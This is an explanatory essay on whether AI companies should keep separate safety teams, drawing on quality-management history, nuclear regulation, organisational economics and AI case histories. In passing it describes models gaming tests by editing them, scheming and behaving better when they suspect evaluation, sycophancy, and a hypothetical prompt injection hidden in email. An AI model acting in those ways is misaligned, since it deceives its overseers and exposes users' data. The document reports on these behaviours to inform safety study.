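# "Safety is everyone's job" and the debate over separate safety teams at AI companies

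## What "safety is everyone's job" claims, and what a reorganisation moves

"Safety is everyone's job" is a slogan from industrial management that some leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have adopted, and it is now central to a dispute over how these companies should organise themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and others build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and employ specialists who try to identify and prevent the harm a model might do. Several AI companies have broken up groups of these specialists, or merged them into larger divisions, and have moved the staff into the groups that do research, train models and ship products.

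"Safety is everyone's job" can mean two things. The first is that everybody who builds a model has duties towards safety, including the engineer who picks the training data, the researcher who decides what behaviour to reward, and the product manager who sets the launch date. Few people dispute this. The debate is over the second claim, that a company therefore doesn't need a separate group whose main task is safety. Elon Musk made both claims when he defended xAI, writing that "everyone's job is safety" and dismissing separate safety departments as often "fake", according to a report on CryptoRank. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made a more modest claim when his company merged its safety and research groups in 2026. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

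The second claim does not follow from the first. Every bank employee has a duty to handle money honestly, and banks still employ auditors. To get from one claim to the other, a manager must also claim either that the specialists' work will go on just as well once it is spread among everyone, or that having a specialist group makes everyone else careless. Manufacturers argued over both points in relation to product quality for most of the twentieth century.

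### Quality in factories, safety in power stations

The fullest account is *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States* (Juran, 1995), by Joseph Juran, an American engineer and consultant who worked in the field from 1924. It begins with the craftsman, who inspected his own goods before he sold them to neighbours. In the factories that displaced him, full-time inspectors worked inside the production departments and reported to the production supervisors. Then, late in the nineteenth century, American firms adopted Frederick Taylor's system, in which engineers planned the work and everyone else carried it out. Output rose, but quality suffered. To restore the balance, managers set up central inspection departments, each under a chief inspector, and moved the inspectors into them over the "bitter opposition" of the production supervisors.

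In the terms of the AI debate, these firms first tried the integrated model, in which specialists belong to the teams that build the product and answer to those teams' leaders. They then switched to a dedicated team, a separate group with its own leader. After the switch, inspection no longer answered to production. But people also came to believe that quality was the inspection department's business, a side effect that today's supporters of integration would recognise. When defective goods reached a customer, senior managers commonly asked the chief inspector why he had let them out, and less often asked the production manager why he had made them that way. Production departments focused on schedules, output and piecework earnings, and senior managers, having delegated quality, knew less and less about it. Having a large quality department did not solve the problem. At its peak, around 1928,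 the Hawthorne Works of Western Electric, a telephone manufacturer, had more than 40,000 employees, and 5,200 of them, about one in eight, worked in the quality department.

After the Second World War, many American firms raised the rank of the quality chief rather than send the inspectors back. Manufacturers had learned during shortages to put delivery dates ahead of everything else, and the higher rank was meant to help him push against that habit. He typically ended up high on the organisation chart but still reporting to the vice president for manufacture, who was responsible for production. Juran's history is good evidence of what managers did and believed, but weaker evidence of cause and effect. He gives no defect rates for firms with and without separate departments, and he had a stake in the remedy because his institute sold training in quality improvement.

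Japanese firms went furthest in making quality everyone's job. Kaoru Ishikawa, the engineer who led this effort, said in a 1969 lecture that American quality control was a matter for professionals, and that Japan had chosen total participation because it suited the country better. *Father of the QC Circle*, from the Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers (JUSE), describes how small groups of workers met from 1962 to study quality methods and apply them to their own jobs. JUSE had registered 340,000 of these circles by the end of 1991, though some no longer existed. The circles were only one part of Ishikawa's system, in which top managers, middle managers and staff also had their own quality work. Making quality everyone's job meant giving people particular tasks and training them to do those tasks.

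American firms that copied the attitude without giving workers the tasks did badly. During the 1980s some consultants urged workers to "do it right the first time". Companies eventually gave the approach up because, Juran thought, most quality problems began in managerial and technological processes that workers did not control. Eastman Chemical trained 10,000 employees in statistical methods, and many forgot them because they had no chance to use them. Juran wanted to move checking from inspectors to workers, which he thought would remove a "police atmosphere", but only if workers knew the quality goals, could see how the process was performing, and had the means to adjust it. Those conditions are hard to meet in AI, because nobody can check whether a model would deceive the people who run it as reliably as a machinist can measure a shaft. Someone building a model may therefore fully accept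 responsibility for safety and still be unable to tell whether she has met it.

The best-known warning comes from Armand Feigenbaum, the American quality specialist usually associated with the slogan. *TQM*, a survey of the field's leading thinkers, credits him with the view that quality is the responsibility of everybody from top management to the unskilled worker, in marketing, research and purchasing as much as in production. According to an article in Quality Magazine, people leave out the other half of his thought, which is that a job belonging to everybody may become nobody's, so quality needs active management and visibility at the highest levels. The article also quotes Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built up the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, as saying that responsibility "can only reside within a single individual". Both men are reported second-hand, but the reports agree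 that a shared duty also needs a named owner.

Other users of the phrase did much the same. The last of W. Edwards Deming's fourteen points for managers ends "The transformation is everybody's job", but Hunter's *The Transformation is Everybody’s Job* notes that Deming also insisted that accomplishing the transformation is a leader's job. In health care, *Quality Is Everyone’s Responsibility*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), tells hospitals that quality does not live in the quality department, but it keeps a quality director as a coach to the rest of the staff. How much of the inspector's old role survives the change depends on whether the coach can stop something as well as teach and persuade.

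Nuclear power is a closer comparison with AI because a single failure can harm people far outside the plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* lists "All individuals take personal responsibility for safety" as a trait of safety culture. The commission cares most about situations in which safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost. The principles of WANO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, make the first claim about as strongly as any industry has, extending the obligation to everyone from the board of directors to the individual contributor.

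The same industry rejects the second claim in binding rules. Under a regulation in the eCFR, the US government's online compilation of federal rules, people who perform quality assurance must have "sufficient authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems and to initiate or recommend solutions. Their work includes checking, auditing and inspecting others' work. For nuclear plants, the main text is Appendix B to Part 50 of the code, which operators must apply to all activities that affect safety-related equipment, according to the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*. EFCOG, an association of US Department of Energy contractors, reproduces a parallel rule that grants "freedom from line management" to the group that carries out independent assessments.

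Appendix B does not require a separate department, though. In the copy on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US regulations, the organisational structure "may take various forms", provided that quality staff have the authority and freedom they need and direct access to the levels of management necessary for their work. The same two questions, what staff can do and whom they can reach, are useful for looking at an AI company's reorganisation, but answering them requires some idea of what safety staff there do day to day.

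### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model starts as a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers. In initial training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers so that the network better predicts each next fragment of a vast body of text and other data. A training run can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Because a run is so expensive, the company makes most of its choices beforehand, including which data to leave out (such as detailed material on pathogens) and how to protect the finished model from theft.

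A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a product. Engineers show the model examples of good answers, people or other models score its attempts, and an algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. Much of what users think of as the model's character comes from this stage, including what it refuses and how readily it admits ignorance. Some of its faults also come from this stage, because a carelessly designed score can reward a model for appearing to finish a task it has not finished. Alignment researchers, who try to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, do much of their practical work in post-training.

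Testing runs alongside post-training and intensifies towards the end. Some testers measure the model's capabilities, while others try to provoke harmful behaviour or measure whether the model gives real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Engineers meanwhile build safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, limits on who gets access, and monitoring for abuse after release. In the last step, launch review, executives or a committee that advises them look at the results and decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. Companies often use a new model internally before then, so a check done only at launch comes after the first people and systems have already been exposed to it.

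Safety work falls into four kinds: research into better methods, testing, building safeguards, and review, which includes objecting. A group that invents a better way to train honesty into a model, or builds a good filter, produces something the model's builders can use, so it has good reason to work closely with them. A test result can help the builders fix a model, but it can also delay the model. A reviewer who objects may offer the builders nothing except a delay. Supporters of integration mostly talk about research and safeguards, while critics have the objector in mind, so the two sides are often discussing different kinds of work.

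### The five things a reorganisation can move

A company can change five things about its safety staff independently. For example, a biologist at an AI company might test whether models give useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen.

*Where she sits* determines what she hears and when. If she shares meetings, code and chat channels with the post-training team, she learns of a change to the model on the day somebody makes it. If she is in a separate group, she may learn of it weeks later from a document. Embedded staff are people who work inside a development team, whoever they report to.

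Her *reporting line* is the chain of managers who set her work, pay and promotion. When the launch slips and the post-training leader needs another person, a manager in that line can take her off the pathogen tests for a month.

*Who controls the budget and compute* determines how much a safety researcher can find out. Compute is the computing capacity that a company uses to train, run and study its models, and her tests draw on the same supply as the next training run and the paying customers. A safety group that has its own leader but no compute has to ask for it, perhaps from the people whose model it wants to examine.

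*Who judges her performance* determines how much being unwelcome harms her career. This normally changes when her reporting line does, but a company can separate the two, for instance by having a committee decide promotions based on feedback from the people she worked with. If most of that feedback comes from the post-training team, she has a reason to stay on good terms with that team, even though her manager isn't on it.

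*Who holds the sign-off right* determines what happens if she finds a problem. A sign-off right is a formal power to approve, delay or block a training run or a launch. It belongs to a post or a committee, so changing people's desks or managers doesn't create or remove it unless the post itself is abolished. It also depends on the other four. The head of a safety group who has the power to block a launch will seldom use it if the test results reach him the evening before.

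The table compares these five across four arrangements. The arrangements are simplified types, and a real company may mix them or use different ones for different kinds of safety work.

| | Fully integrated | Safety group under the head of research | Embedded staff who report outside the team | Independent dedicated team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where staff sit** | In a research, training or product team | In their own group within the research division | In a development team | In their own group, outside the divisions that build and sell models |
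| **Whom they report to** | The leader of that team | A safety lead, who answers to the head of research | A safety leader outside the development team | Their own leader, who answers to the chief executive or the board |
| **Who controls budget and compute** | The team's leader | The head of research, who weighs safety against other projects | The outside safety leader pays the staff; the host team often controls the compute | Their own leader, within a total that the chief executive or board sets |
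| **Who judges performance** | The team's leader, largely on the team's goals | The safety lead, subject to the head of research | The outside safety leader, often after asking the host team | Their own leader |
| **Who holds sign-off rights** | The managers who also answer for the deadline | Usually the head of research, on the safety lead's advice | The outside safety leader, if the company grants the right | The team's leader, if the company grants the right |

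Two entries in the bottom row are conditional because a team can be independent in every other respect and still have no power to stop anything, in which case its leader can only advise. A safety group under the head of research (the second column) is still a dedicated team with its own leader and task, and an executive can truthfully say that the company has kept one. But it has no route to the top that avoids the person responsible for producing the next model. Juran's quality managers, who reported to the vice president for manufacture, were in the same position.

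The strongest argument for integration is about timing. A model's behaviour depends on many choices about data, rewards and tests, and the builders make most of them months before any review. Specialists who arrive at the end can do little more than sort good products from bad, as the old inspection departments did. By then the company has paid for the training run, and the cheap remedies are no longer available. A specialist who works in the team can change the choices themselves. Engineers also have less excuse for leaving their mistakes to others if no other department exists to catch them. The argument assumes, however, that a specialist's findings still carry weight inside a team with a deadline.

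Critics rest their case on the rare occasions when safety and the schedule conflict. On an ordinary day the builders and the safety staff both want a model that works and does no harm, so the organisation chart hardly matters. But when a test comes back badly in the week of a launch, with a competitor's model already out, the company needs somebody who understands the result, whose job is to object, and whose pay, compute and promotion do not come from the person who wants to launch. Full integration abolishes that post, however conscientious each employee may be, because everyone has another job to finish first. The critics' claim does not settle where such a person should sit. As under Appendix B, the person needs authority and access to senior management, and a company could in principle give both to someone on the post-training team.

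## How safety staff gain influence by working inside model development

Rules like Appendix B protect quality staff when they object. Supporters of integration emphasize that a safety specialist on the team can also change the many small decisions developers make about a model without any dispute.

### From a bad result to a changed model

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning, the score-driven part of post-training, to teach a model to write software. A program called a grader runs tests on the model's code and scores the results. Partway through training, the model starts editing the tests so that its broken code passes.

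A safety researcher on the team sees signs of misalignment while the run is still going. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks such signs across training steps and uses them when deciding whether to continue or modify a run. Someone in a separate group with access could read the same charts, but she would have to know which run to watch and when.

The researcher on the team also knows which choices are still open. Her colleagues fixed the pretraining data months ago and can't change it now. They can change the grader tonight and the mix of practice tasks next week, but after that they will freeze the model for launch testing. An outsider who doesn't know this schedule may recommend a good change too late for the team to make it.

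She can then make the change herself by writing a grader that gives no credit for tampering, trying it on a smaller model and adding it to the run. An OpenAI advertisement for a post-training researcher shows how much such a person can do. The job may involve turning failures into training data or new tests, and taking an improvement in behaviour from discovery through to launch. This is a general research post, so a safety researcher outside the team would have to persuade somebody in a job like it to spend several days on her problem.

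Finally, her colleagues owe her favours. If she gave up a weekend to repair the team's testing software, its leader is more likely to agree when she asks for two days to repeat an experiment than when a stranger does. Several AI safety experts made a related point to The Information after OpenAI folded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling far more capable future systems, into its wider research division. They thought that separating the team might have been a problem all along, partly because it can create an us-versus-them dynamic. *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (2024), which reported their views, also said that critics had good reason to be sceptical, since the new structure appeared to put more power directly under Sam Altman, the chief executive.

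The software example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a model that fakes its tests is a poor programming assistant. The team's leader would want the problem fixed even if he did not care about safety.

### A veto without information

An outsider with a veto may still need favours, because a veto can give her less control than it appears to. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) explained why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. A board of directors has the right to reject a company's plans, but it often approves whatever the managers propose because they know far more about the alternatives.

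Their model has a superior and a subordinate, who must choose one project or none from several that look alike until somebody investigates them. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. Each can raise the odds by working harder. A superior who knows the projects picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well his favourite serves her interests. If neither knows anything, they do nothing. The superior's expected payoff is therefore

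EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost to her of finding out. The middle term is the rubber stamp. Because α is above zero, an ignorant superior does better by approving the proposal than by refusing it, even though she knows that the subordinate may have chosen it to suit himself.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an executive with the final say learns enough to judge for herself in 20% of launches, while the builders know their options in 90%. She decides 20% of launches on her own judgement, and in 8% nobody knows enough to propose anything. In the other 72% (0.8 × 0.9), she approves the builders' proposal on trust, so the builders effectively decide those launches even though she has formal control over all of them.

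A launch makes this worse. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior investigates less when a decision is urgent, and may approve without checking at all if delay would do enough harm. She also investigates each proposal less when she oversees many subordinates. If she waits for the paperwork, she may have to accept what she is given for lack of time, as they note happens to company directors and outside thesis examiners. A safety reviewer who first sees the model in launch week is in the same position.

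An inspector with a veto may also find that people tell her less. In one version of the model, the subordinate can share early information that makes it easier for the superior to investigate. If their aims differ enough, he withholds it, because a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. He would share it if the decision were his. This supports the case for integration, since people may tell a colleague without a veto things they would keep from an inspector. But that colleague can't act on what she hears if the team's leader disagrees.

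The rubber stamp assumes that the superior gains, on average, from a project she hasn't examined, which may not be true for safety. An executive with revenue targets may expect to gain from an unexamined model, but a safety officer may think it could do enough damage to outweigh the benefits of launching it. She would then refuse by default. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar case in a footnote. If one of the possible projects would seriously harm the superior, and the subordinate can prove which one it is, she can use her veto to get that information by withholding approval until he provides the proof.

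Whether that works for AI depends on what builders can prove. They can give a reviewer test results, training logs and records of what a model did with a given tool, all of which can be checked, but they can't prove that the model would never deceive its users. A reviewer who insists on that proof would block every launch, and one who accepts less has to judge how much evidence is enough, which again takes the knowledge that insiders have. A veto therefore works best when the company has agreed on a list of required evidence well before the deadline.

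Investigating harder also has a drawback in the model. When the superior interferes more, the subordinate has less reason to study the options himself, because he expects her to override him. Builders who think the safety department will decide anyway may stop looking for hazards, much as the production managers in Juran's history left quality to the inspectors. Aghion and Tirole's argument is theoretical, though they illustrate it with company histories, and they say real authority is hard to measure. The best direct evidence on how safety staff acquire real authority comes from university laboratories.

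### Radiation and biosafety officers in 71 laboratories

For *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), the sociologist Huising followed two groups of safety staff at a large American research university for two years. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw pathogens, toxins and other biological materials. The groups had similar qualifications and the same mandate, and each group's chief chaired a university committee that approved laboratories' proposed work. Huising compared the groups in the 71 laboratories that both oversaw, so both dealt with the same scientists.

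The difference was in who did the chores. The biosafety officers concentrated on expert advice and left waste collection and emergency clean-ups to contractors, other departments and the laboratories themselves. They visited for annual inspections and training. The health physicists did everything, including collecting waste, delivering supplies and wiping floors and sinks to check for contamination, and they visited each laboratory at least once every two weeks.

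These visits taught the health physicists things that no written protocol contained. One who had worked at Eastern for 40 years could tell when people were tense because they were close to a discovery or about to publish, and he visited their laboratories more often then because that was when they made mistakes. The same might be true of a team at an AI company in the last weeks before a launch. The visits also let the health physicists do favours. They lent a demanding professor their own laboratory space during a renovation and moved his equipment for him, and in return he gave them information about his department for years. The most senior of them once climbed into a vent room to change filters, a filthy job that had nothing to do with radiation.

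The favours mattered when the university set up a new compliance system through which managers could hear scientists' complaints. Scientists raised seven complaints about the health physicists' rules, all of which the health physicists settled inside the laboratory, and 13 about the biosafety officers, who settled only two. The other 11 reached managers, who made the biosafety officers write down their procedures and then handed much of the officers' work to the academic departments. Managers also moved the disposal of needles and broken glass from the biosafety officers to the health physicists, who asked for more staff and money in return.

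Health physicists and biosafety officers both had an unpopular rule that laboratory doors must stay closed. A health physicist would listen to the grumbling, agree that the rule was a nuisance, and come back over the next two days to wave through the door. The biosafety officers reprimanded people once a year. When complaints reached managers, the biosafety officers admitted that no specific regulation required closed doors, and the university changed the policy.

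This is good evidence that presence and practical help can win cooperation that a job title can't. The equivalent chores in an AI company might be cleaning training data, repairing graders or keeping the testing software running. But the health physicists Huising studied, though they spent their days in other people's workplaces, remained a separate group with their own chief. No laboratory head set their pay or decided their promotions, so they were not integrated in the sense used in the AI debate. The university's reform was closer to making safety everyone's job, since it was meant to move responsibility for compliance from the specialists to the departments and researchers. The health physicists kept their influence partly by declining to write down what they knew, which stopped the transfer.

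She also measured complaints and control over work, but did not measure safety. Before the reform, the two approaches did not differ in recorded accidents or failures. In some ways the health physicists' method made problems harder to see. One of them said that if you find something wrong in a laboratory you fix it, and then "there is no record" and nobody outside knows. That is fine for a stray needle, but if embedded safety staff treated a deceptive model the same way, the executives deciding on its release would never learn how often colleagues had quietly patched it. Huising adds that scientists at Eastern outranked the safety staff and did not want to take over the safety work themselves. AI researchers may well want to, since many of them regard the behaviour of models as their own subject.

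### Safety methods that became product methods

The influence safety staff gain by working close to model developers shows up in how companies train their models. The best-known case is learning from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, each comparing two short clips. They wanted a way to train systems towards goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a score.

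Long Ouyang and colleagues then applied the idea to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). The project, run by OpenAI's alignment team, produced the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the second model rated highly.

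Human evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the unmodified model of the same size, about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks that required answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The main reinforcement learning stage took less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3's initial training. OpenAI made these models the default for its paying developers in January 2022, and it trained ChatGPT by nearly the same method later that year.

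The episode shows why it helps to be close to the product. The team used prompts that OpenAI's customers had written and could work on the company's largest model. Early versions did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, which would have mattered to any product manager. The paper calls this loss an "alignment tax", and the researchers reduced it by mixing some of the original training back in. An outside group that only recommended human feedback might never have done that work. But the people who did it belonged to a named alignment team with its own leaders, so the episode does not show that OpenAI needed to dissolve such a team to get its methods used.

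Anthropic's Constitutional AI followed a similar course inside a company whose founders had made safety its stated purpose. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, describes the method. Models trained on human feedback had tended to become evasive, because raters rewarded refusals to discuss anything sensitive. The researchers instead wrote a short list of principles, had the model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to them, and trained it on the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human judgements about harm, though people still judged helpfulness. The resulting models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, and they more often explained their objections instead of just declining.

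Anthropic used the method to train Claude, its commercial model. A written constitution still guides Claude's training and behaviour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. The method also appealed commercially because it needed fewer people to read and grade disturbing material, and because customers dislike an assistant that won't answer.

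Newer methods are harder to trace into products. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, reported an attempt to train models out of scheming, or pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. They taught versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that a user would need, before acting. Across a large set of test situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

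Part of the thirtyfold reduction in covert actions may have come from the models behaving better when they suspected a test. After the training, they mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and when the researchers changed how far the models recognised a test, the rate of covert actions changed too. A few serious failures also remained. The researchers experimented on special versions of the two models, and OpenAI did not announce that it had added this training to a released one, though it described other steps it had taken to make GPT-5 less deceptive.

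Testing for such behaviour is now routine. OpenAI's evaluations for its recent GPT-6.2 models cover whether a model conceals or misrepresents the obstacles that stop it finishing a task. The company has also compared how models behave in tests and in real use. Models that did a lot of what it calls metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what would be expected if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Only people with access to live usage can make that comparison, which is an argument for having safety researchers inside the company and close to its products.

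OpenAI researchers have since designed a method that fits into the existing training process. They added a small share of realistic conversations to the ordinary reinforcement learning stage and rewarded the model for traits such as truthfulness, admitting uncertainty and accepting correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, covering subjects such as deception, flattery and health questions. It also resisted harmful prompts better and remained as easy to steer towards helpful ends. A post-training team could adopt a change of this size fairly easily. The Decoder, which reported the results, did not indicate that OpenAI had used the method in a released model.

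### The moves at Google and OpenAI

In April 2024, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that Google was moving the responsible-AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He wanted to change how these teams worked at crucial points in development, make responsibility clearer at every level, and strengthen the feedback loop between models, products and users.

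BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that responsible-AI teams across the business would move under Google DeepMind, but the memo described a narrower move. Google had recently put other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group, where it was spending more on testing, and it was also standardising launch requirements for AI features. It moved some specialists closer to the builders while strengthening a central check on what they built. This is more cautious than full integration, and anyone who cites Google as an example of integration should mention both changes.

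In the memo, Pichai presented the whole reorganisation as a way to simplify decisions and work faster, and he credited an earlier merger of research groups with accelerating the Gemini models. He offered no measure of whether moving the responsible-AI teams would make those models safer. Six months later, in *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) announced further changes to keep increasing the pace of progress, including moving the team behind the Gemini app into Google DeepMind. AI News (2024) quoted him again promising better feedback loops, along with faster deployment and more efficient post-training. Working closer to model developers evidently helps any team that is moved, and the Gemini app team had far more users to represent than the responsible-AI staff did.

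In 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over Google DeepMind from Hassabis and oversee Gemini model development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. They did not mention the safety or responsibility teams. Those teams' work may have continued unchanged, but the announcement does not show how much influence they gained from the 2024 move.

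OpenAI gave a similar reason for a smaller transfer. In September 2025 TechCrunch reported that the company was moving its Model Behavior team, about 14 people who shaped the personality of its models, into the much larger post-training group. Mark Chen told staff it was time to bring this work closer to core model development. The team was only partly a safety team. It worked on tone and style, but also on political bias and sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy had forced OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update that April.

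The move made practical sense because a model's personality comes from post-training. A later OpenAI advertisement for work on personality in agent post-training suggests that personality work stayed there. It asks for people who can explain why one response feels thoughtful and another doesn't, and who enjoy "ambiguous capability problems". It lists the people responsible for safety boundaries separately, among the colleagues the recruit must communicate with. Personality work had gained access to the training run, and the company now described it as a way to improve the product. OpenAI published no before-and-after figures showing whether the move reduced sycophancy. The Next Web reported that Chen gave the same practical reason, on a larger scale, for merging safety and research in 2026.

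### When safety would cost the product something

The methods that companies adopted from safety research also made the product better. InstructGPT followed instructions, which customers already wanted. Constitutional AI gave Anthropic an assistant that was less evasive and cheaper to train. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α was close to 1 in these cases, so the builders and the safety researchers favoured nearly the same project. These cases don't show whose choice would have prevailed if the two groups had disagreed.

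While collecting training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's team told contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, although it reversed the order for the final evaluations. The resulting model produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic text. The method had made the model better at giving users what they asked for, which made it safer when they asked for something safe. OpenAI had to add protection against harmful requests by other means.

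Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, tried to remove the conflict. In its founding statement, the company committed to the purest form of the integrated model, in which the same engineers advance safety and capabilities "in tandem" as technical problems, with safety always ahead. The founders also promised to build no product before a safe superintelligence, and said that their business model would insulate the work from short-term commercial pressure. They evidently thought that combining safety and capability work was not enough without that insulation. Google and OpenAI, which have products to ship every few months, have combined the work without insulating it from commercial pressure.

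Evidence that proximity works when interests conflict would be a case in which builders accepted a change that lost them users, revenue or several weeks because a colleague with no power to compel them asked for it. The record of successful methods is a different kind of evidence. The closest example is Huising's account of the closed-door rule. The scientists gained nothing from the rule and found it a daily irritation, but more or less followed it for a health physicist they knew. The rule was only a small burden, though, and they needed a licence from the committee his chief chaired. The licence was not enough by itself, since the biosafety officers had the same kind of committee behind them and still lost their rule. Safety staff who join a post-training team gain the health physicists' daily presence, but they may give up the separate chief and the committee.

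## How separate safety and ethics teams get bypassed

The biosafety officers in Huising's study had a separate chief and a committee, but they still lost much of their work after scientists complained about them. Supporters of integration think dedicated safety teams in AI companies invite the same treatment. Interviews with people who have worked on ethics and fairness in technology firms support much of this view, but also suggest that moving specialists into product teams would solve only part of the problem.

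### A review that comes too late

Suppose a company is building an assistant that reads its users' email and sends replies. In January the product manager settles the design and promises a launch on 1 May. She doesn't contact the safety team, because there is nothing to test yet. In mid-April she sends the team a form, and a tester discovers that a stranger can hide instructions in an email that make the assistant forward the user's private messages.

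In January, the designers could easily have prevented this by making the assistant ask permission before writing to a new address. By April, the engineers have trained the model to act without asking, the designers have finished the screens, and the sales staff have shown the product to customers. The safety team can ask for a six-week delay or settle for a warning in the settings menu. If it asks for the delay, the product manager misses the deadline her boss judges her on, and she tells her colleagues why. If it settles for the warning, she learns that its objections are negotiable. Either way, she has a reason to send the next form later, or to describe the next product so that it doesn't seem to need one. The safety team then knows less about what the company is building and gives more general advice, which gives her better grounds for her low opinion of it.

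Nobody in this example is hostile to safety, and real ethics workers describe similar situations. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI, the industry's usual name for efforts to make AI fair, accountable and safe. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at industry talks, conferences and webinars. They contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused to take part, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

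The ethics workers interviewed mostly found product teams agreeable. But the teams often consulted them only after training a model and shortly before releasing it. By then, the teams had to rush to act on any suggestions, if they could act on them at all. Ethics workers who joined while a product was still an idea could change its direction. One thought that early involvement would remove most of the teams' annoyance, and wondered why teams came to ethics review so late.

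A director at a large technology company, who did not work on ethics himself, told researchers that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. He said that small teams could not audit every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch checks. He added that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, but academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

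He is right that a dozen specialists can't study every launch at a company with tens of thousands of employees, and this is a good argument for putting some of them, or at least some of their knowledge, inside the product teams. His confidence in the product teams' own checks seems less justified, since outsiders kept finding problems he believed did not exist.

Some managers don't know whom to consult. The researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether their companies had a responsible-AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. Six replies are far too few to support a general claim, but they fit the rest of the interviews.

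### Why product teams have little reason to ask

Product managers decide how a team uses its time and money, and their companies judge them on launches and on numbers such as revenue or monthly users. Ali and colleagues describe an intern at a company that made its money from users' attention. His job was to measure the benefits of adding friction, or small obstacles that slow down harmful use, to the product. Nobody had to prove that leaving the friction out was safe, but to get it added, his team had to show that the company would lose more money without it than with it. He never saw evidence that concrete while he was there, so the product stayed as it was.

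Ethics workers adapt to this. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This is sensible and probably gets many small problems fixed. But like the safety methods that OpenAI and Anthropic built into their assistants, it works only when the safer product is also the better one.

Consulting the specialists is also usually voluntary. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people, most with some formal responsibility for ethics, at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. A senior research leader told them that the people who use an ethics process have to see value in it, and that if it is only a roadblock, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". A team without authority therefore has to be useful every time, even when its honest advice is to stop.

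Making the process compulsory may not be enough. Metcalf and colleagues warn that checklists can create the illusion that a company has dealt with ethics once and for all. They also warn that new procedures can backfire, citing research on banks that took more risk after appointing risk officers. Safety teams at frontier AI companies may take part in every review and still be pressured to narrow the scope of their work, or to sign off too early, so that a model can meet its release date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists this internal pressure among developers' conflicts of interest.

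### Insiders get bypassed too

People who work inside product teams have this problem too, so distance can't be the whole explanation. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) drew on 17 interviews and five workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. They included data scientists, designers, engineers and product managers who had worked with colleagues in different roles on fairness, the effort to stop AI systems treating some groups worse than others. Few of them were outside reviewers.

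Colleagues also bypassed people who worked on fairness without belonging to a separate department. One researcher described engineers and data scientists walking out of meetings and leaving the researcher to write down the principles everyone was supposed to follow. When a designer scheduled a second workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already done that and got the answer. Most of the companies studied did not count fairness work in annual evaluations, so it fell to a few motivated people who often did it in their own time. The study also cites earlier work in which colleagues came to see designers who raised such concerns as a "blocker".

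Everyone in the sample had chosen to work on fairness, and most were at large companies, so the study is good evidence about what committed people experience but can't show how often fairness work succeeds. It also shows how integration works when the specialist's task is in nobody's job description.

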